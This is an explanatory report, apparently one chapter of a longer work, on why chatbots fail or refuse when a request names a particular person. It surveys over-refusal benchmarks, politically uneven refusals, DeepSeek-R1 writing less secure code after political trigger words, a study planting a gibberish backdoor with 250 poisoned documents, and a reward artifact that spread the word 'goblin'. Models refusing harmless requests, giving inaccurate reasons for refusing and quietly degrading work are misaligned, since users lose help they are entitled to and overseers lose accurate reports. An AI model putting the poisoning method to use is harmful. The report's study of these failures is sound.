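These findings suggest that changing one letter in a famous person's name can completely change a model's answer to a factual question about them. A model should answer "basketball" when asked "Which sport does Michael Jordan play?", but it might apologise instead when asked about Michael Joordan. This is a prediction, because Ferrando and colleagues reported which feature responded to "Joordan" but not what a chatbot replied.

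A model that answers by default, as Qwen3-1.7B did on obscure subjects, might instead invent a sport for Joordan. A model may also treat the two spellings as one name, as with "Shakespere", and answer correctly, or it may identify the wrong person, as Gemma did with "Leo Barnhart".

The "David Mayer" error doesn't fit this pattern, because a model that relied on recognising names should have had at least as much trouble with "David Meyer".

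A learned reaction to a name should also depend on the request. Haiku guessed a sport for Michael Batkin in plain text but declined in a chat. The "known" and "unknown" features matter most when the model has to recall something, so an unfamiliar name should cause little trouble if the user only wants it repeated, or supplies the facts for a biography. Because software chooses tokens partly at random, the same question may get a refusal on one attempt and an invented answer on the next.

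In every case the model writes the reply itself, and the chat stays open. If the model tells a user that there is no record of Michael Joordan, the user can explain that he meant the basketball player, and the model can use that correction in its next answer.

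## How training can tie a refusal or a fault to a name

A chatbot can also decline a request about somebody even when it has plenty of facts about them. The tuning examples that teach a model to refuse rarely include the reason a request is unacceptable, so the model has to infer it from what the refused requests have in common. If they often share a word or name, the model may learn to refuse whenever it appears, even in a harmless request.

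### How a word becomes a cue

Suppose 50 tuning examples contain the word "kill", and the developers want a refusal in 48 of them. A model that refuses every request containing "kill" gets 96% of them right without using the rest of the sentence.

A much simplified model shows how this happens. It gives every word or phrase *j* a weight *wⱼ*, adds the weights of those in the request to a starting value *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

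*z* = *b* + Σ *wⱼ*

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

During training, each refused example raises the weights of the words in it, and each answered example lowers them. If training ends with *b* = −2 and a weight of 4 for "kill", the request "How do I kill a person?" has *z* = 2 and an 88% chance of a refusal. "How do I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a computer program, but it has the same chance of a refusal if the tuning examples never mentioned Python processes and the phrase still has a weight of zero. If the examples had included enough harmless questions about Python processes to lower that weight to −5, the chance would be 5%.

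A real language model takes account of how words combine, so it can usually tell these two requests apart. Researchers call it lexical overfitting when a model relies too heavily on single words. This can also happen with a name. If every tuning example that mentions a notorious murderer ends in a refusal, none of them shows that a history student may ask about him.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is an early test for over-refusal. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and 200 harmful prompts for comparison. Many of the prompts form near-identical pairs, such as one about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. The harmless prompts include 25 privacy questions about public figures and organisations, and 25 about fictional characters. The table shows how many of the harmless prompts each model refused outright.

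| Model | All harmless prompts | Privacy, public figures and bodies | Privacy, fictional characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 12% | 44% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 4% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 8% | 52% |

Mistral's model did well on harmless prompts partly because it refused few prompts of any kind. Without the safety prompt, it fully refused only 23.5% of the harmful prompts, while Llama 2 refused nearly all of them.

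GPT-4 refused 13 of the 25 privacy questions about fictional characters, which included one about James Bond's social security number. Nobody's privacy was at risk, so the model was probably reacting to the kind of information the user wanted. Llama 2 similarly declined to give the location of Rishi Sunak's office, although he was the British prime minister and the address is famous. A different name in the same question might well have produced the same refusal.

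In another case the name does seem to have been the trigger. Llama 2 refused to engage with questions that mentioned Hitler when it had its original system prompt, but explained why he invaded Poland when that prompt was removed. The model's weights were the same both times, so the safety instructions in the system prompt must have caused the refusals. A learned reaction to a name can therefore appear in one product and not in another that uses the same model.

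Röttger and colleagues thought lexical overfitting probably caused most of the refusals, because the models kept failing on prompts that used alarming words in obviously harmless senses. They could not check this against the tuning examples because neither Meta nor Mistral had published them.

### Over-refusal in newer models

Newer models seldom fail XSTest. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran it on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found refusal rates of 0.4% to 2.8%. On FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, the rates were 15.2% to 45.2%. XSTest has been public since 2023, and developers may have tuned their models on its prompts or similar ones, so a good score on it is now weak evidence that a model seldom refuses harmless requests.

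Refusal rates also vary widely between models. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests them on biology questions that range from ordinary research to work that somebody could misuse. Amazon's Nova Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused 0.6% of the prompts, while Kimi K2.6 refused 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, which is hard to explain if its refusals depended on risk. One possible explanation is that particular terms triggered the refusals.

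A model can also do well on one test of over-refusal and badly on another. *aiXamine* (2026) ran four such tests. Two models with public weights, which it calls GPT-120B and GPT-20B, had notably low scores on OR-Bench but did well on the other three. OR-Bench is a set of 80,000 harmless prompts that look toxic, in ten categories.

Even words that should reassure a model can make it refuse more often. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that a court or prosecutor could run on its own computers. The models refused more often when prompts presented the user as having legal authority. The paper cites a study of cybersecurity requests in which models also refused more when told that the work was authorised. The models may have learned that people who mention their authority often want something forbidden.

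Some of the requests that go unanswered in these products are blocked by separate classifiers rather than refused by the model. On the hardest part of OR-Bench, Jordan found that a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, while the model refused 6.2%. The classifier therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the unanswered prompts.

This helps reconcile two of Anthropic's claims. In its July 2026 system card for Opus 5, a report on the model's tests, Anthropic said the model had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers around Claude Fable 5.1 would continue to block some harmless uses and were more likely to intervene than those around Opus 5.

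Training a model to refuse more harmful requests can still make it refuse more harmless ones. In Anthropic's tests of cyber-related requests in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused harmless ones more often.

### Flyers criticising heads of state

Few of the prompts in these tests differ only in a name. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, came closer to changing only the name in its study *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Researchers sent the same seven requests about different governments and leaders to ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

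Of the ten places in the study, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or hardly enforce them. For each place, the researchers asked about a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the government as a whole. They sent every request five times, for a total of 14,000 requests, and received 13,524 answers.

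The gap between the two groups appeared only when the user wanted critical material.

| Type of request | Refused, restrictive countries | Refused, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Critical material (a protest flyer or satirical limerick) | 34% | 14% |
| Yes-or-no opinion (three questions) | 41% | 41% |
| Material about violence (a justification or satirical limerick) | 92% | 94% |

The Board controlled for several other explanations. It ran all the tests in March 2026, in English, with one system prompt and the same settings. It reached the models through Google and Microsoft APIs using an Australian internet address, so the user was never in a country whose laws were at issue. It switched off the two cloud services' extra safety filters and received no error codes from a content filter. The wording of the refusals also varied, so they probably came from the models themselves.

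The Board counted a neutral or flattering flyer as a refusal because the user had asked for criticism. Trained classifiers sorted the answers and matched human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample of 390.

In a statistical analysis that allowed for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal (refusals divided by other answers) were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive countries. The confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so it is much clearer that the odds were higher than by how much.

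Whether a model refused a request could depend a lot on which leader the request named. This table gives the number of refusals in five requests for a protest flyer.

| Leader in the request | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, US | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, UK | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
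| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes claimed that it could not make such flyers about any political leader, then made all five about Trump. Gemini 3 Pro did much the same when it refused to criticise Xi. For almost all the requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, Gemini's reasoning mentioned legal penalties or laws against insulting the monarch. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons do not reliably explain why it refused.

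The prompts in these pairs differ in more than the leader's name. The flyer prompt also names the country, so "China" may have had as much effect as "Xi Jinping". The Board did not compare refusal rates for named people with those for offices and institutions, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

The Board could not determine the cause. The refusals may come from attitudes in the models' training text, caution introduced in tuning, or deliberate restrictions, and the cause may differ between models. State media is one possible source of such attitudes. Fortune (2026) reports on a *Nature* study which found that Chinese state-controlled media gets into training data and can change how models answer questions about China. The study concerns the content of answers and does not show that the same text makes a model refuse to produce a flyer.

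The results for Taiwan make it unlikely that the models were simply following local law. Taiwan protects political speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The model may have learned to be cautious about anything related to Chinese politics.

The gap is not inevitable. GPT-5.2 refused about equally often for both groups, 24% and 23%, and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for critical material at all. (The Board's figures for some models are inconsistent. It reports that Gemini 3 Flash never refused such a request either, but elsewhere gives it a 25% refusal rate for Taiwan.)

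### DeepSeek's two layers

A politically sensitive name may also change an answer that the model does not refuse. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, a study of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights. The researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer. For example, the system prompt might tell the model that it was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The descriptions had nothing to do with how the code should work.

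The researchers sent each combination to each model five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model rated how vulnerable the code was to attack. On 85 answers that a human also rated, this second model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

When the prompt didn't describe who the code was for, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China banned in 1999. In one example, R1 wrote a payment program for a financial institution in Tibet and described it as following PayPal's best practices, but the program exposed secret values and was not valid code.

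CrowdStrike reports an increase of almost 50% for Tibet, relative to the baseline. The absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 68 vulnerable answers out of 250 instead of about 48. Code for an industrial control system may also be harder to write than code for an unspecified customer, so a fairer comparison would use the same system without mentioning Tibet. A few of the 121 descriptions would probably look bad by chance, and CrowdStrike does not explain how it allowed for this.

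CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to comply with Chinese rules on political content may have given words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. It compares this with emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. CrowdStrike presents its explanation only as a possibility, because it had too little information about how DeepSeek trained R1.

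Some evidence suggests that training can pass the effect from one model to another. DeepSeek made a smaller model by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and CrowdStrike found that this model largely shared R1's biases and often had them more strongly. But this does not show which stage of R1's own training produced those biases.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in these cases it often planned the program in detail, then replied that it could not help. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". The researchers ran the bare model, with no external filter that could have blocked the answer at the last moment, so R1 must have learned to refuse.

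DeepSeek's app also appears to use an output filter that checks an answer after it has begun to appear, as ChatGPT's apparently did with "David Mayer". When the app became popular in January 2025, users reported that it would begin to answer a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, then replace the text with a short message that the subject was beyond its scope.

The learned refusal is in the model's weights, so it comes with every copy, including those that other companies run on their own servers. The filter affects only people who use DeepSeek's own service.

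### A fault learned from 250 documents

The associations in these models probably came from many examples, but a model can learn a fault tied to one string from surprisingly few. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). They planted documents in the training text of their own models to try to make each model produce gibberish after one particular phrase and write normally otherwise.

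The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents in the training text. Models did not learn the fault from 100 documents, but all four sizes of model learned it from 250. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The table shows what small share of the standard amount of training text this was for each size.

| Parameters in the model | Training tokens | Share from the 250 documents |
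|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, yet the same number of documents was enough to affect both. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models much harder to affect.

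To measure the gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which shows how hard a text of *n* tokens is to predict. If *pᵢ* is the probability of token *i* given those before it, then

perplexity = e^(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A perplexity of 200 means that each token is as hard to predict as a random pick from 200 equally likely ones. The text was noticeably worse once perplexity rose by 50 after the phrase. In the models with 250 or 500 planted documents, the increase was over 200 by the end of training.

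In a related experiment, the researchers trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a particular string. The model generally stayed in English after similar-looking strings, so a learned fault can be almost as sensitive to exact spelling as a string match. Further training on ordinary text gradually weakened the fault.

There is no evidence that any known failure on a name arose this way. ChatGPT's error message for "David Mayer" looked nothing like gibberish. A common name would also appear in much ordinary text, which might teach the model to treat it normally despite a few hundred strange documents. The experiment did not test this, and it used models of at most 13 billion parameters, while most commercial chatbots probably use much larger ones.

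### The goblins in ChatGPT

Training can also make a model use a word too much. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit mainly to "Nerdy", a personality users could choose for the chatbot. During training, software scored answers for how well they fitted this personality and tended to give higher scores to those that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

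The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT. The word "goblin" also became more frequent without the personality, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with that personality. According to OpenAI, some of the rewarded answers later became tuning examples, which taught the model to use the word more generally.

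OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the system prompt of its coding tool, Codex, where it appeared twice. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction was never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

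## How to tell which part of the system failed

When a chatbot fails on a name, the user sees only an error message or a strange answer, and either can have several causes. An outsider can still narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. The test prompt should be harmless and require an answer that contains the name.

1. Repeat the prompt, each time in a new chat with memory and web search switched off. String matching gives the same result for the same text, so a mixture of failures and normal answers suggests that the model is responsible, unless some of the answers left out the name.
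2. Change one letter in the name. If the new spelling also fails, exact string matching and an under-trained token are both unlikely. If it works, either is possible, but the model may also simply recognise one spelling and not the other. Then change only the capitals. Many filters ignore case, but "DAVID MAYER" usually produces different tokens from "David Mayer", so if both fail, an under-trained token is unlikely.
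3. Replace the name with that of someone equally famous in the same line of work. If that fails too, the problem is probably the kind of request and not the name.
4. Ask the chatbot only to copy the name. A model that has no facts about a person can usually still do this. An output filter or an under-trained token will normally cause a failure here too.
5. Send the original prompt to the same model through the API. If it works there, the model can write the name, and the cause is probably the app's filter, its system prompt or a differently tuned version of the model.
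6. Note when the failure happens. An error before any text appears fits an input check, but also an output filter that holds text back. A break in the middle of a word fits an output filter and makes a refusal by the model very unlikely. If a complete answer disappears, other software removed it, because a model can't delete what it has already written.
7. Read the stop reason, if the API returns one.
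8. Find out how the tokeniser splits the name. If all the pieces are common in other words and names, an under-trained token is very unlikely.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose "David Mayer" fails in five trials out of five and "David Meyer" in none. If the spelling made no difference, any five of the ten trials would be equally likely to fail. There are 252 ways to choose five trials from ten, and only two of them separate the spellings completely, so the probability of such a clean split is

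*p* = 2/252 ≈ 0.008

This is the two-sided result of Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts. A less complete split is much weaker evidence.

| Failures with one spelling | Failures with the other | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |
| 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.048 |
| 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.17 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.21 |

The calculation assumes that nothing else changed between the trials. A tester who runs all the "Mayer" trials during a ten-minute outage and all the "Meyer" trials after it will also get five failures for the first and none for the second. Alternating the two spellings avoids this problem.

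The failure that first drew attention to the name should not count as evidence that the name causes errors. If a chatbot fails at random on 2% of prompts and 1,000 users each send one prompt, about 20 will see an error, whatever name they typed. But if one of them then tests the same name five more times, the chance that all five fail at random is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion.

It takes many more trials to show that a name works reliably. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, is

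*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a name works in all 20 trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, or one chat in seven, at 95% confidence. With five trials and no failures, the upper limit is 45%. A tester would need 299 trials without a failure to bring it below 1%.

Consistent failure doesn't prove that a filter is responsible, because a model can refuse the same prompt almost every time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested models on the same prompts repeatedly and found that they refused most of them consistently. At temperature 0, where software always picks the most likely token, models switched between refusing and complying at least once on 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 1, which allows more randomness, they did so on 12% to 24%. Some of these apparent switches were errors by the judge that sorted the answers.

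### What the APIs report

The stop reason is the most direct evidence an outsider has, but its meaning varies by company. The table compares three ordinary endings, using Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* and the equivalent pages from Google and OpenAI.

| Why the answer ended | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model finished | "end_turn" | "STOP" | "stop" |
| It reached a stop string set by the programmer | "stop_sequence" | "STOP" | "stop" |
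| It reached the length limit | "max_tokens" | "MAX_TOKENS" | "length" |

A programmer can set a stop string, a sequence of characters that ends the answer when the model produces it. Suppose a dialogue-writing program uses "David:" as a stop string so that the model doesn't write David's lines. Answers will then break off at "David:" but not at "Davina:", just as if the name David were blocked. Anthropic's response includes the string that caused the stop, but Google and OpenAI return the same code as for a finished answer.

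When one of Anthropic's classifiers stops an answer, the response usually names a policy area, though this can be left blank. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five areas: cyber harm, biological harm, help with competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and general harms. None is specifically about privacy or named people, so the response shows that a classifier intervened, but not that a name triggered it. If a request fails validation before it reaches the model, Anthropic returns a 400 error instead.

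Google's codes are more useful for names. Google reports a blocked prompt in one field and a blocked answer in another, and has a code, "SPII", for answers flagged for sensitive personal information. Programmers using OpenAI's API can request separate moderation scores for the prompt and the answer. Microsoft's responses include notes covering both its own profanity list and customers' blocklists, so a surname that matches a rude word should show up there.

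A response without a flag may still have gone wrong. In an example posted on Microsoft Tech Community, a list called "ChineseBlockList" stopped a prompt, but an answer came back with the normal finish reason and the note "The contents are not filtered". The output filter had apparently not run. An empty answer also doesn't prove that a filter blocked it. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes ends its turn without writing anything, typically after receiving tool results.

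Testers should look at the company's original response where they can, because other software may rename its stop codes. For example, Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a stop by Anthropic's classifiers as "content_filter", which is OpenAI's term.

A tester can see how a name is split into tokens by running it through a public tokeniser, such as OpenAI's, with the same leading space and capitals as in the prompt that failed. For models that offer log probabilities, OpenAI also lists each output token with the bytes it represents. If the model copies a name and every token has a log probability close to 0 (a probability close to 100%), the model has no difficulty writing that name.

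### Signs of five causes

The table lists the usual signs of each cause. "Other string rule" means string matching elsewhere in the product, for example in billing or in the code that prepares requests.

| Cause | How certain is failure? | Does one changed letter help? | What does the user see? | Does it happen in the API? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter that matches strings | Nearly certain whenever the answer contains the name | Usually | A fixed message, or text that breaks off or vanishes | Often not; otherwise usually with a filter code |
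| Other string rule | Nearly certain whenever the string is in the text searched | Usually | A fixed error, a charge or nothing unusual | Only if the API applies the same rule |
| Under-trained token | Likely whenever the tokeniser produces that token | Usually; a new space or capital may also help | A wrong word, nonsense or an answer that ends early | Yes, with the same model |
| Unknown-entity refusal | Varies, and mostly affects questions of fact | Only if the new spelling is a name the model recognises | An apology or a request for details, in varying words | Usually, though the system prompt matters |
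| Trained refusal | Varies with the request, but can be nearly certain | Often not, if the person is still recognisable | A refusal in varying words, often with a reason | Usually, though the system prompt matters |

An output filter reacts to a string in the chatbot's answer, while other string rules can react to it elsewhere. If the chatbot fails when the string is only in a file or an instruction, and the answer has no reason to contain it, an output filter is unlikely to be the cause.

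A model may refuse a request about a person because it lacks facts or because it was trained to refuse such requests. To tell which, the user can supply the facts and ask for a short biography based on them. This should help if the model only lacked information, but a model trained to avoid the person may still decline.

Only the first row fits all four signs in the "David Mayer" case. Ars Technica found that the blocked names failed consistently in ChatGPT, with fixed messages, but not in the API. Felton found that ChatGPT could still write "David Meyer".

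HERMES.md fits the second row because the exact capitals mattered and the error was about the account's balance. The user had only asked Claude Code to say hello, so an output filter would have had nothing to match. Testing the API would not have helped, because API customers pay for every request anyway.

When given the name SolidGoldMagikarp, the model wrote an unrelated word in an otherwise normal reply. Capitalising the k prevented the error. The same token also caused problems in GPT-3, which programmers used without the ChatGPT app, so the app was not the source. Checking the tokeniser confirms that the problem comes from tokenisation, since the whole name is a single token.

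A Gemma model declined to discuss Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player. The best test for a case like this is a second invented name. The model should decline that one too, answer the same question about Michael Jordan, and copy all three names correctly. If it gives Wilson Brown a career instead, it is guessing, because it has no facts about him.

### What can spoil the results

Companies can fix a fault without announcing it. Just before Ars Technica published its article on the blocked names, it discovered that ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again. A normal answer in a later test therefore doesn't show that the earlier reports were wrong. OpenAI has offered programmers a code that identifies the configuration behind each answer. The code can reveal such changes, but OpenAI now lists it as deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop relying on it.

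Testers should record the exact message, the product and model, and the time and time zone. OpenAI asks for these details, and the request ID if there is one, when a user reports that it has repeatedly blocked a harmless request.

Old copies of web pages can mislead people and chatbots. A September 2025 copy of Anthropic's page on refusals says that when a classifier stops a response, no further message comes with it, and gives a test string for triggering a stop. By late 2026, the page described a category and an explanation for stops, and no longer included the string. Someone who found the old copy could wrongly conclude that a response with an explanation came from the model, or that the classifiers were off because the test string had no effect.

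The model that answers may not be the one the user chose. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the app by default sends the request to an Opus model, shows a notice, and stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation. The API does this only if the programmer has set it up. Someone comparing the app with the API may therefore be comparing two different models.

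Repeated trials on the API can also test the wrong model. After a switch to a second model, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to that model for about an hour. Anthropic recognises a conversation by a code computed from its text, so five identical prompts may count as one conversation, and only the first would test the intended model. Testers can avoid this by leaving the switching feature off and checking the model's name in each response.

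OpenAI has similar systems. Willison (2025) quotes the head of ChatGPT, who wrote that OpenAI had begun to test switching models for individual messages when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. According to The Decoder, users would notice the switch only if they asked which model was active. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes sending suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2, but in that case the API's logs show which model responded.

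A failure can also depend on text the user didn't type or on what the user did earlier. Anthropic says Fable 5's safety checks cover memory, files and search results as well as the latest message. For some models, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on every request from an account with a lot of recent activity it considers risky. A second person should therefore repeat the test from a different account.

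More than one cause can also affect the same name. Suppose an app's filter blocks a name, and the model has separately learned to decline questions about that person. In the app, the filter would block even a harmless greeting that includes the name. A tester who gets a refusal from the API might wrongly conclude that the model caused that failure too. DeepSeek appears to combine a learned refusal with a filter in this way.

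### Why asking the chatbot is not enough

Users often ask the chatbot what went wrong, but it may have no information about the cause. In August 2025 the social network X briefly suspended the account of its own chatbot, Grok. VICE reports that Grok gave several conflicting reasons, including software bugs, complaints from users and a ban for hate speech. Gizmodo quotes another reply in which Grok denied that it had been suspended. Elon Musk, who owns X, called the suspension a "dumb error" and said Grok didn't know the reason.

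A model likewise has no information about a stop by a filter that gives it no feedback.

When the model itself refuses, the cause is inside the model, but its explanation for refusing may be wrong. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites several studies in which models' explanations left out or misdescribed what had determined their decisions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) covers experiments in which researchers planted hints to the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

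Other evidence is more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped other models predict what it would do next, and helped more than explanations written by different models, even stronger ones. A model may therefore have some information about itself that an outside observer lacks. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models were no better at predicting their own temperature setting than that of other models.

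A chatbot's explanation is therefore unreliable, but users can test it. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) asks a model whether it would refuse a request, then sends the same request in a new chat, where the model has no record of its prediction. Users can copy this method. If a chatbot claims that it declined to write about someone because he is a private citizen, the user can make the same request about another private citizen in a new chat. If the chatbot complies, its explanation was at best incomplete.
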